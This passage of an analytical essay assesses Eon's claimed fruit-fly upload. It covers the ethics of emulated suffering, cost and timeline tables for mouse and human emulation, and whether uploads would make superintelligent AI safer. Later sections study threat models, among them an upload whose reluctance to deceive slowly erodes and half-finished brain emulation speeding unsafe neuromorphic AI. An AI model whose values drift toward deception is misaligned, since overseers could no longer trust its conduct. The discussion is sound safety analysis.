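An animal has to learn what two colours mean before anyone can test its reaction to a colour in between, and testing its memory across a gap also requires learning. Eon's fly cannot learn, so it could not take either test. It walks and grooms in a lifelike way, but the body software produces those movements, and they are not why Birch thinks flies may be sentient.

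Barron and Klein's argument depends on the central complex combining information from the senses with information about the body's movements and needs. Eon's model includes this region because the FlyWire connectome does. But Eon's post describes no signals to the brain about hunger or the position of the legs, and Eon has not reported whether the compass works. A person under general anaesthesia still has all their wiring but usually feels nothing, so the right wiring alone cannot be enough.

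The argument therefore fails whatever one thinks about insects or functionalism. A permissive functionalist has no evidence that the right kind of computation is happening. A stricter functionalist would object that all the neurons in the brain model follow the same simple equations. People who think experience requires a living body would reject the claim from the start.

Andregg said only that the fly was conscious "in a limited sense", so he might argue that a partial copy of a brain has partial experience. But nothing suggests that experience increases steadily with how much of the brain a program reproduces. If running part of a brain is enough for a little consciousness, Shiu's model may have been conscious before Eon gave it a body, and Andregg would need to explain why nobody owed it a rich environment then.

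This doesn't prove that the virtual fly feels nothing, but it does mean that the fly's resemblance to a real one is no good reason to worry about it more than about other software of similar complexity. A "rich environment" would make little difference to the virtual fly anyway, because it can hardly respond to its surroundings or remember them.

### What would change if the emulation were faithful

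A faithful emulation of a fly would need other flies to interact with, as well as better surroundings. Birch described experiments to 80,000 Hours in which living flies could see other flies through a glass partition but could not interact with them. The isolation disrupted their sleep. If an emulation were accurate enough to reproduce this effect, leaving it alone in a sandpit might harm it.

Testing would raise a more serious problem. Researchers learn what neurons do by silencing or damaging them, and software makes it easy to do this thousands of times. Birch warns that unlimited experiments on sentient emulations could cause an "explosion of suffering", and that people might dismiss the danger because a virtual insect cannot talk about its feelings.

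Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports Sandberg's view that researchers should be as reluctant to pinch an emulated mouse's tail as a real one's. He suggests giving the emulation virtual painkillers or leaving out the systems that produce pain. For a fly, researchers might disconnect the neurons that carry signals about harmful stimuli towards the brain, which are described in *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* (2025). The emulation would then no longer respond to danger as a real fly does, which might be acceptable in a study of smell but not in a study of escape.

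Pausing a faithful virtual fly would probably do it no harm. Eon's software already stops the brain model each time it calculates the body's next movement. A fly could not notice a pause, even one that lasted a year, because none of its neurons would be active. Saving a fly at the moment of an injury and replaying that moment would be much worse, since each replay might hurt the fly.

Deletion is harder to judge. Sandberg told Live Science that an emulation could be destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing only its memories since the backup. He thinks this seems less bad than an ordinary death. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of his paper, also raises the question of how to treat several copies running in parallel. Deleting one of two identical flies might seem like a small loss, but injuring both could cause pain to two animals.

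Copies also complicate the best ethical argument for emulation, which is that it could replace experiments on living animals. Birch told 80,000 Hours that researchers could make very precise changes to an emulation instead of injuring a living brain. He opposes banning attempts at brain emulation because he considers it inconsistent to block a possible replacement for animal research while experiments on clearly sentient animals continue.

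The benefit depends on how many times researchers run the emulation. Suppose an emulated fly is one-tenth as likely as a living fly to feel pain, and that the pain would be equally bad. Replacing one living fly with one emulated fly would cut the expected suffering by 90%. But if a laboratory ran the experiment a million times because each run cost little, the expected suffering would equal that of 100,000 living flies.

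Treating virtual flies like real ones would not currently give them much protection. *The Interests of Digital Minds* notes that British scientists need a licence for experiments on living vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, but this leaves out fruit flies. If flies may be sentient, Sandberg's analogy is a reason to treat living flies better too.

Birch would require companies to hold a licence if their work creates even a small risk of producing an artificial sentience candidate, and the licence would commit them to a code of practice that includes transparency. He also argues that regulation should be in place before the technology arrives. This is relevant to Eon even though its fly is probably harmless, because the company wants to emulate a mouse next, and the evidence for sentience is much stronger in mice than in flies.

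The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants to go further and pause research that "knowingly risks" creating artificial sentience. Birch objects that if "knowingly" implies belief, the pause would cover almost nobody, since few AI researchers believe they are about to create a sentient system. But Andregg has said he thinks his company already has a conscious fly.

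## Whether an emulated insect would open a route to general AI

People who wanted general AI were interested in brain emulation long before anyone had mapped a fly's brain, because it seems to offer a way to build it without working out how intelligence works. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap covers the microscopes needed to image a brain finely enough, the methods needed to turn the images into a working model, and the computers needed to run it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of forecasting research, describes emulation as a path to general AI that does not depend on progress in machine learning.

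The reasoning has four steps:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. They do so through physical processes that a computer can reproduce.
3. Engineers can scan a human brain in enough detail to set up the program.
4. Running the program would therefore produce general AI, even if nobody understood why it was intelligent.

A perfect emulation of a fly would test the method on a small brain, but it would not be general AI, because a fly is not generally intelligent. In the essay that Clark quoted, Wissner-Gross argued that if a simulated fly brain can sense and act in a closed loop, emulating a mouse becomes a question "of scale, not of kind".

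### Copying a brain without understanding it

Nobody is born knowing a language or any arithmetic, so a useful copy of a human brain would have to include what an adult has learned or be able to learn it.

The claim that a computer can reproduce the relevant processes is easier to accept for intelligence than for consciousness, because a program that writes out a correct proof has produced a real proof. But a wiring diagram with one simple neuron model is probably not enough to reproduce those processes.

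Scanning a brain is mostly a matter of time and money. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, mapping a mammal's brain is difficult but faces no fundamental limit, because researchers can preserve dead tissue, then slice and image it for as long as they need. Recording the activity of every neuron in a living mammal's brain, however, runs into physical limits. People building a human brain emulation would therefore know the brain's structure far better than its activity.

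The weakest part of the argument is the idea that copying requires no understanding. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* argues against this idea, which it tentatively associates with Robin Hanson, an adviser to Eon. One example of reverse-engineering in the essay is asking why some neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for the hormone oxytocin.

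Someone copying the brain might not need to know what the receptors are for, but would need to know that they are there and how they change the cell's behaviour. Copying therefore requires a good theory of neurons, even though it may not require a theory of intelligence. Knowing what a circuit is for also helps when the copy goes wrong, as Minnick's team found when they repaired their virtual fly's sense of smell.

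### What a working fly emulation would settle

A faithful fly emulation would show that the method can work at least once. It would also let researchers test which biological details matter. For example, they could remove the neuropeptides or simplify the neurons and see when the model stopped behaving like a fly. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends this "detail-first" approach in small animals before anyone spends heavily on mammals.

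The answers would be valuable because scanning destroys the brain, so a team can't rescan it for something it missed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, warns that a team could scan a human brain and then discover that it had failed to label an important molecule.

A small brain is also the best place to learn how to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and chemistry. A mouse emulation would depend on such predictions, because the best recordings cover only about a million of the mouse's 70 million neurons.

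Schons, who led the 2025 report, thinks the first brain to pass this test is more likely to be a zebrafish larva's than a fly's. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google have recorded 70,000 neurons in a single larva and then scanned the same animal's brain, so they can compare its wiring and activity directly. That comparison isn't possible for the fly in FlyWire, because there are no such recordings of its neurons.

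Even a perfect emulation of a fly would not settle how mammals learn. The memo distinguishes between a neuron's responses from one millisecond to the next, which biologists understand fairly well, and the changes in its connections over hours and weeks, which they don't. These changes also seem easier to disrupt. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, whereas a dose of a benzodiazepine, a common sedative, can stop them forming memories. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but general AI has to keep learning as it works.

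Measuring the learning rules is hard because the microscopes that can resolve individual synapses require dead tissue, so they can't show the same synapse before and after it changes. The memo's alternative is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and then examine each one. A million measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. Working out the rules for a fly would help, but they might not carry over to the mammalian cortex.

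Researchers would also learn little about individual memory from emulating a typical fly. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic too. This could be a problem for general AI, because much of what an adult knows is probably stored in connections that differ from person to person. The knowledge might survive if engineers took the wiring from one person and only the neurons' general properties from others. Averaging the wiring as well might produce something closer to a newborn, which would need working plasticity and years of education.

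### How much less Eon's fly settles

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* sets out seven scales for judging brain models, each running from pure simulation to full emulation. Eon's brain model does well on some and is at the bottom of others:

| Scale | Eon's brain model | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Taken from a connectome | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
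| Share of neurons | Nearly the whole brain | Nearly the whole body |
| Cell types | Excitatory or inhibitory | Many types, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity | None | Connections change, grow and disappear |
| Detail of each neuron | A single point with a voltage | Several compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems |
| Timing | Fine enough for single spikes | Microseconds or faster |

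The report counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. The version Shiu's team tested only just qualifies, with 127,400 of 139,255 neurons (91%).

The model's best scores come from the connectome, and giving the model a body improved none of them. It scores lowest on plasticity and neuromodulation, which a system needs to learn and adapt its behaviour. So Eon's fly provides almost no new evidence that copying a brain could lead to general AI. The earlier feeding and grooming experiments do provide some evidence, because they showed that a rough copy can predict what particular circuits do.

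Another problem with Wissner-Gross's remark about the mouse is that somebody would have emulated the worm *C. elegans* long ago if size were the main obstacle.

Schons describes a 2024 simulation at human scale, in which researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI. It covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of normal speed, so it took about ten hours to run. It did not produce a thinking machine, and there was no reason to expect one, because the team lacked data on the brain's wiring. They had to guess it from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and they gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times too few.

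### From fly to mouse to human

The gap in size is still enormous. The table combines figures from Schons, the 2025 report and the LessWrong memo:

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 139,255 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 50 million | Roughly 260 billion | 170 trillion |
| Largest map showing synapses | Whole brain | 1 mm³ (0.2%) | 1 mm³ (0.00007%) |
| Electron microscope time for a whole brain | Already scanned | 80–100 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |
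| Proofreading one neuron by hand | 20–30 minutes | 40 hours or more | More than 3.5 hours |
| Proofreading the whole brain by hand | About 58,000 hours | 2.8 billion hours | 300 billion hours |
| First convincing emulation, according to Schons | In 3–8 years | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Cost of that emulation | About $100 million | About $1 billion | Tens of billions of dollars |

The mouse's synapse count is extrapolated from a mapped cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which has 523 million synapses. A mouse brain is about 500 times that size, but other regions may be more or less densely connected. The proofreading totals for the fly and the mouse are the time per neuron multiplied by the number of neurons. The time per human neuron is surprisingly low, perhaps because a small sample contains only pieces of most neurons. At 40 hours per neuron, as for the mouse, the human total would be more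 than ten times higher.

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's and about 3.4 million times as many synapses. One person working 2,000 hours a year could proofread a map of a fly's brain in about 29 years, but would need 1.4 million years for a mouse's.

Proofreading is also where software has helped most. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing its own mapping method, estimated that a mouse connectome made with electron microscopes would cost $300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that Schons says cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost roughly $90–260 million. E11 Bio wants to reduce this further by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, so software can tell neighbouring cells apart by colour.

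Once proofreading is cheap, the microscopes become the bottleneck. The memo says that 20 electron microscopes "took" about four years to scan a mouse brain, but nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution, so the number must be an estimate. A human brain is 2,400 times larger than a mouse's, so scanning one at that rate would cost something like $100 billion.

Expansion microscopy, which needs only light microscopes, could be much cheaper. The best current system images 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 mm³ a year, so a human brain would need some 900,000 microscope-years. Faster existing microscopes would cut this to about 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to around $4 billion, but their resolution is still too low to trace every connection. The memo's estimate assumes that somebody will combine their speed with the slower system's resolution.

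Recording activity is further behind than mapping. The best optical methods can record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons puts the requirement for a whole mouse brain at 14 billion readings a second, 700 times as many. A human brain would require more than a thousand times the mouse rate.

Researchers have begun to combine the two kinds of data. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, they recorded 76,000 cells in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex while the mouse watched video clips, then mapped the same tissue. Those cells are about 0.1% of the neurons in a mouse's brain.

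Schons says his dates are optimistic. His mouse estimate assumes that someone first succeeds with a brain of under a million neurons. He also says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

### Eon's two-year mouse

Eon's original promise implied a fully emulated mouse by mid-2027. In March 2026, The Decoder reported a two-year target, which moves the date to early 2028.

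Neither date is realistic for a faithful emulation. Schons thinks recent advances could let researchers map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, far quicker than the McGovern Institute's 10 to 15 years. A project funded by the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, so Eon would have to map 30 times as much by the same year. It would then need to work out how the neurons behave and check the result against living mice.

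Eon argues that it works differently from academic laboratories, and its *Upload the Human* says the company is treating the problem as an "engineering sprint instead of a decades-long research program". The team includes Richie Kohman, a specialist in expansion microscopy, and an efficient company might well scan tissue faster than a group of university laboratories. But a sprint works best when engineers already know what to build, and nobody yet knows which details a mouse emulation needs. Eon had also raised only $3.5 million before the video, less than half a percent of Schons's estimate for a mouse.

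As of early December 2026, Eon does not appear to have reported any results from a mouse. A Nexithon Technologies article about the company that month still led with the fly from March.

Eon could still announce an "emulated mouse" on time if it used the term as loosely as it used "uploaded" for the fly. Schons estimates that about 20 GPUs could run 70 million very simple neurons. Eon could fill the gaps in the connectome with statistical guesses and attach the network to a virtual mouse that could already walk. The result would be a simulation on the scale of a mouse brain, but it would not bring general AI closer.

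### Whether emulation could arrive before general AI

Even if every premise of the 2008 argument is true, copying a brain matters as a route to general AI only if it gets there before other methods, which now looks very unlikely. In March 2026, the month of Eon's video, leading AI models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people could solve in full, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

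AI is also doing more of the work of building AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Language models were made without copying a brain, whether or not they already count as general AI. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. General AI likewise only has to do the work, and need not do it the way a brain does.

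The memo puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest if general AI does not arrive first, and general AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes a later estimate to Sandberg and Bostrom, of about a 50% chance of emulation by 2064. These are guesses about technology that nobody has built, but the dates for emulation and general AI hardly overlap, and AI's progress during 2026 has widened the gap.

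The memo also asks how long emulation would take if general AI arrived tomorrow. It assumes that AI would make proofreading almost free and design much better experiments, but three slow physical stages would remain:

- learning how human neurons respond and change, which would take 3–12 months because neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature;
- scanning and emulating at least one mouse and checking its behaviour, which would take 2–4 months;
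- preparing and scanning a human brain, which would take another 2–4 months.

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives an estimate of about six months if everything works the first time, and more likely over a year. Its summary is more pessimistic, giving "several years".

A year may be too optimistic. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 fast microscopes, which factories would have to build while the neuron experiments were still running. A team might also want to emulate a monkey before a person, and checking whether an emulation behaves normally over months would take a long time.

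A superintelligent AI might find a quicker method, but the memo gives good reasons to doubt it. A scanner has to pick out features about 15 nanometres wide throughout the brain. The imaging methods that work on living brains are either thousands of times too coarse or reach only about a millimetre deep.

### More money and faster neuroscience

Supporters of emulation can reply that the field has never had serious funding. Fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and the memo puts the field's annual budget in the low tens of millions of dollars, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions. The memo concedes that spending on that scale would bring emulation significantly closer.

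Money would help most with scanning, because twice as many microscopes can scan a brain in half the time. It would do less to speed up the search for the rules by which neurons learn. A small field also can't put a billion dollars to use quickly, because new laboratories need years to hire and train people.

The European Union has already tried a large investment, the Human Brain Project, which had roughly €1 billion over a decade, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report. Several of the goals it took up from an earlier project, Blue Brain, proved harder to reach than expected. Money could still work now, because researchers have insect connectomes, which they lacked when Blue Brain began in 2005, and much more data on neural activity. A well-funded programme might produce a good emulation of a fly or fish within Schons's three to eight years, perhaps sooner. A human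 emulation would still arrive long after general AI unless AI progress stopped.

The other reply is that AI itself will speed up neuroscience. PATHFINDER, for example, removed most of a bottleneck that Schons once thought made the whole idea absurd. Specialised programs like this could make brain maps much cheaper without being general AI.

Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. If AI made half the work instantaneous, the other half would take as long as before.

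A more capable AI could speed up the remaining half too, by choosing the right experiments and working out the learning rules from fewer measurements. But an AI that could do all this would already be close to general AI. Emulation might then arrive decades earlier than Schons expects and still not be the first route to general AI.

Emulation remains a fallback if machine learning stalls or governments halt it, because work on emulation has different main bottlenecks and could continue. That is a reasonable argument for funding some of the research, but AI is not stalling, so it is a weak reason to expect an emulated insect to lead to general AI.

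### Whether brain maps will yield algorithms for AI

Andregg also hopes to find the "intelligence algorithms" that evolution invented. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the 2025 report, similarly mentions reverse-engineering "evolution's solutions to hard computational problems". This is a much weaker claim than the one about copying, because it doesn't require scanning a human brain and a single circuit in a fly might be enough.

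This route also depends on understanding how the brain works, which copying is supposed to make unnecessary. An emulated fly would be a list of millions of connections that behaves like a fly. An AI engineer would still have to work out which connections solve a problem, how they do it, and whether the same method works outside a fly. An emulation would make this easier, because researchers could switch off any neuron and repeat the same moment as often as they liked.

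There is some historical support for this, since the ideas for artificial neural networks and for convolutional networks, which look for the same visual pattern across a whole image, both came from biology. More recently, Jin and colleagues found that a network with a fly's real wiring learned to control a virtual fly more accurately than a rewired one. That is the best evidence so far that a connectome contains something useful to machine learning. But the task was to move a fly's body, which a fly's brain evolved to do, so the result may not carry over to language models, which have no such body to control.

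The memo argues that neuroscience now contributes very little to AI. An appendix, which its author produced with the help of Claude, sorts 20 major advances in the field by how much they owe to neuroscience:

| Influence of neuroscience | Number of advances | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | Neural networks (1958), convolutional networks (1989) |
| Weak | 5 | Attention (2014), temporal-difference learning (1988) |
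| None | 13 | Backpropagation (1986), transformers (2017), diffusion models (2020) |

Counting advances like this is crude, because the neural network is only one of the 20 entries but nearly all the others build on it. One good idea from biology can therefore matter more than a dozen from engineering. The dates are more informative, since both strong cases are more than 35 years old. Neither came from a connectome. Influence has also often run from AI to neuroscience. Temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from prediction errors, came from psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found signs of it in dopamine neurons nearly a decade later.

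The memo then estimates how much $100 million spent on emulation would speed up AI:

neuroscience's share of AI progress × the investment's share of relevant neuroscience = 3% × 7% ≈ 0.2%

That is less than one day per year of AI progress. The calculation treats every dollar of neuroscience as equally useful, which undervalues a tool as unusual as a working emulation. The memo also considers a more hopeful case, in which AI progress stalls and neuroscience supplies the missing idea. If there were a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saved five years, neuroscience as a whole would speed up AI by about 10%. The memo describes this estimate as generous, and nothing in 2026 suggests that AI progress has stalled.

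Brain maps could still produce useful algorithms for particular jobs. Flies steer, navigate and learn to avoid dangerous smells with about 140,000 neurons, and the same methods might be useful in small robots. The case for AI in general would be more convincing if a circuit from a connectome, given equal training, beat the best engineered design at a task no fly has ever faced.

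## Whether brain emulation would make advanced AI safer

Emulation could still be worth pursuing for safety, even if it is a slow way to build general AI. Andregg ends his thread of 8 March with this idea. He takes it for granted that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will arrive, and asks what form it will take and who will get to participate. His argument has four steps:

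1. A few laboratories are building opaque AI systems, and everyone else can only hope that these are "aligned", meaning that they share human values.
2. An accurate upload keeps a person's values, memories and moral intuitions.
3. An upload can run fast enough to keep up with AI.
4. Emulation therefore allows people to flourish alongside superintelligence.

The worry about AI is reasonable. Marblestone and Payne point out in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that developers train language models partly on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This training shapes a model's outward behavior but may not change its internal drives.

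But an uploaded brain would also be opaque. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk that favours emulation, Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", programmers' term for tangled code that is hard to change safely. Researchers could read the activity of every simulated neuron, which they can't do in a living person, but they would still have to work out what it meant. The 2026 LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that engineers can already see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a human head.

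Even a perfect upload that keeps its owner's values would be aligned only with that one person, who may be selfish or cruel. A decent person might also change after becoming software with unusual power. Andregg promises that an upload will be "editable" as well as aligned, but editing a mind is an obvious way to change its values.

### Earlier versions of the proposal

Salamon makes a more detailed case in her talk, which is based on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman. She imagines an arms race in which one side leads by four years, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. If that side had emulations of researchers that ran 1,000 times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of working time to make AI safe. She also expects that people could prepare safety measures in advance, because emulations would be more familiar than an alien AI.

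A researcher who writes as davidad has proposed a crash programme to upload people before 2040. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion on LessWrong, presents the plan as an alternative to slowing AI down. The programme would "simply" run uploaded alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive. Davidad credits Andregg and Rob McIntyre with an early estimate that the plan's microscopes would cost about $100 billion.

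Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, uses "digital people" to mean detailed simulations of particular people that could be copied and run at different speeds. He thinks advanced AI might come first and speed up the science needed to make them. He also warns that digital people could have terrible lives if whoever owned the computers could do anything to them. *Digital people could make AI safer* considers the idea as a safety proposal but concedes that digital people seem a long way off, while AI may not be.

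Supporters have also suggested that emulations could do the work people would otherwise want AI for, which might make a ban on AI easier to accept. Another of their suggestions is that engineers could gradually enhance an emulated person into a superintelligence with human values.

### How many emulations could run

All these plans need computers that can emulate a human brain at a useful speed. The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a GPU widely used for AI. The estimate is rough, and its author had Claude's help with the detailed calculation, but the reasoning is easy to follow.

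A straightforward simulation would update each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. The arithmetic alone would take about 200,000 GPUs, and moving the data in and out of memory would take even more. Most of those updates are unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. A more efficient program would update a synapse only when a signal reached it.

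Memory then becomes the main limit. The computer has to store the strength and recent history of every synapse, including the information it needs for learning. The memo puts this at about 3.5 petabytes, and each GPU holds 80 gigabytes:

3,500,000 gigabytes / 80 gigabytes ≈ 44,000 GPUs

The memo rounds this to 40,000. Its lower estimates assume that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses, but nobody has tested this on a detailed brain simulation. Deleting them would save money at the risk of changing the person's character, which the copy is meant to preserve.

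The memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents in the world by the end of 2026 and a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Nobody can emulate a human brain yet, but these figures give an idea of the scale:

| GPUs per emulation | Cost per hour | Emulations on 1% of the world's AI chips | Emulations on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
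| 40,000 | $80,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

Andregg supports his claim about speed by noting that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. That comparison is misleading because each GPU has to simulate millions of neurons. With 20,000 GPUs, each would simulate 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to update them. Each step of the simulation covers 100 microseconds of brain time, so running at ten times human speed would leave only 10 microseconds per step. The memo therefore puts the practical limit at about five times human speed.

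At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give the researchers 20 years of working time, not 4,000. Twenty years could still be very valuable, but there would be few researchers to use that time, and AI systems could work during the same four years.

Emulation compares even less favourably with AI. The 20,000 GPUs needed to run one emulated person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at the same time. Building more data centres wouldn't change that ratio. Larger AI models would reduce it, but even if each copy needed 100 GPUs, 200 copies could run on the hardware needed for one emulation.

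Emulations would also be expensive compared with living people. Running 20 of them for a year would cost about $7 billion at the memo's central estimate. If they worked at five times human speed and never slept, they would do the work of about 440 full-time researchers. The same money could hire 17,500 living researchers at $200 an hour.

Supporters can reply that safety may depend more on trust than on the amount of work done. For example, a few reliable uploads could check an AI's most important decisions. This is a better argument than the one about speeding up research, but living people with good AI tools could do the same checks. Uploads would have an advantage only where decisions had to be made a few times faster than a person could manage, but not hundreds of times faster.

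The cost also undermines Andregg's hope that emulation will widen participation. One upload would cost about $350 million a year to run, so very few people could afford to take part.

The memo cites an estimate that a computer might match the brain's useful thinking with several hundred times less computation than the detailed simulation needs. Engineers could try to achieve this by training a smaller network to imitate an emulation. According to the memo, this could work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour but probably wouldn't capture how their beliefs change over months. The main reason for trusting an emulation is that it works the same way internally as the person does, and that reason wouldn't apply to a network trained only to imitate them.

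### How a copy could lose its values

The fly dispute is most relevant to the claim that an upload keeps a person's values. In both the digital sphinx and the hobbyist's simulation with the runaway loop, the behaviour was convincing even though the brain model was badly wrong.

A faulty human upload could be just as hard to spot. It might recognise its family, tell the right stories and give kind answers in an interview, even if the processes behind those answers differed from the original person's. The difference might appear only in an untested situation, such as having control of a powerful AI.

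In the discussion of davidad's plan, Sandberg asks whether uploading would produce human-like minds or "humanish" ones, which behave similarly but work differently. He expects that researchers can tell by checking whether the upload's responses have the same causes as a living person's. He also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many examples of something is to be the real thing.

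The sphinx faked only one behaviour, so it doesn't refute Dennett's principle, but it does show why the tests need to cover many behaviours as well as the model's internal workings. The internal tests are hardest to do on people, because nobody can record all of a living person's neurons for comparison.

An upload that can learn might also not keep its values. Researchers cannot use Eon's fly to study this, because it cannot learn and any preferences built into its wiring will stay the same.

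Small chemical changes can affect a person's character without making them incoherent. The memo's examples are SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant that alters how people process emotions, and a small genetic difference in a single enzyme that affects how people think. An upload whose synapses changed in slightly the wrong way might likewise remain recognisable but learn differently, handle emotions differently and gradually develop another personality. According to the memo, a worse error could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

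Suppose an error made an upload 0.1% less reluctant to deceive people each day. After a week of tests, its reluctance would have fallen by only 0.7%, which nobody would notice. After three years, it would have fallen by two-thirds. An upload running at five times human speed would go through those three years in about seven months.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way to stop this drift. Engineers could test an upload thoroughly, save it, and replace each working copy with a fresh one after a short time. This would keep the upload's values stable but erase whatever each copy had learned. If the saved version had a hidden fault, every copy would share it.

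An upload that can't learn has a similar limitation. The LessWrong discussion compares it to H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. Such an upload might answer questions well, but it could hardly carry out a research project lasting months. An upload that can learn would be much more useful, but its values would depend on the brain's learning rules, which are poorly understood.

Researchers may be tempted to fill such gaps with machine learning. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this would weaken the case for trusting the result, because it is much easier to train a system to be useful than to make it work as a human mind does. Such a system might act like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as its artificial learning rules took effect.

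Lappalainen's model of the fly's visual system is a small example. Some trained versions scored almost equally well even though their T4c cells responded in opposite ways, so a good score didn't show that training had filled the gaps correctly.

Enhancing an upload would add to the risk. If a sedative or antidepressant can change how someone feels and remembers, making that person superintelligent could change them much more. The effects might be harder to understand than those of modifying an AI system whose structure engineers had designed.

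### What happens if the project gets only halfway

Attempts to emulate people could also make AI more dangerous before any emulation worked. Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2008 roadmap with Sandberg, explained this in a 2014 article in The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He expected efforts to copy the brain to lead first to "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person. A crude emulation with a "distorted human-ish mind" might come next, and a faithful emulation only after that.

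Bostrom worried that engineers could build neuromorphic AI without fully understanding it. He compared this to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. In a 2017 comparison of three routes to general AI, Eth notes that Bostrom considered the neuromorphic route less safe than either designing AI from scratch or emulating a particular person.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops the objection further. It agrees that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be "quite bad". An AI company could use a brain-like method of learning long before anyone could copy a whole person, while the safety benefits come only once the copy is accurate enough to have human values.

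The essay considers two ways around this problem. A project could keep its results secret until it succeeded, but that would be hard if many people worked on it for many years. It could also try to copy brains without understanding them. But anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a small piece of cortex first, and an AI company could then study and train that piece.

Leaving out long-term learning would avoid some of the danger, because the project would not have to discover the brain's learning rules. But the essay compares the likely result, a person who functions for about a minute, to a modern language model, which companies already have at a much lower cost.

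One reply from supporters of emulation is that their research might not help AI very much, because it doesn't necessarily require an understanding of the brain's algorithms. Randal Koene and Sandberg reached this conclusion, according to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. It may be true of scanning, but it is less convincing for learning, because a useful upload has to form new memories and researchers would therefore have to find out how synapses change.

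A better reply is that machine learning has already advanced so far without help from brain research that a half-finished emulation would not make much difference. The discussion of davidad's plan raises the possibility that short timelines for AI have made the danger of neuromorphic AI "moot", and AI's progress since then has strengthened this reply. But the reply also weakens the case for emulation. If AI is that far ahead, a finished emulation will probably arrive too late to help people manage the first superintelligent systems.

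Another reply is that some brain research could help with safety more than with capabilities. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, supports mapping brains but hopes that scientists will take longer to reverse-engineer the cortex. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, who also favours brain maps, explains that the cortex seems to run a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI companies might copy. Innate drives, such as those behind loneliness and compassion, instead depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain.

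According to the reader, biologists characterise only about ten of those groups a year, so finishing would take centuries at the current rate. A connectome could show them which groups to study first. The essay's author replied that people have often promised a large gain in safety for a small gain in capabilities, with bad results, but conceded that the essay's argument was not mainly about projects that only make brain maps.

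Marblestone and Payne likewise want to map the brain circuits involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour, which might help engineers design better goals for AI. This would not require uploading a person, and partial results could be useful. Their safety argument for connectomes is more promising than Andregg's, although nobody has yet shown that a map of these circuits would make an AI system behave better.

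### Copying, selection and an emulation economy

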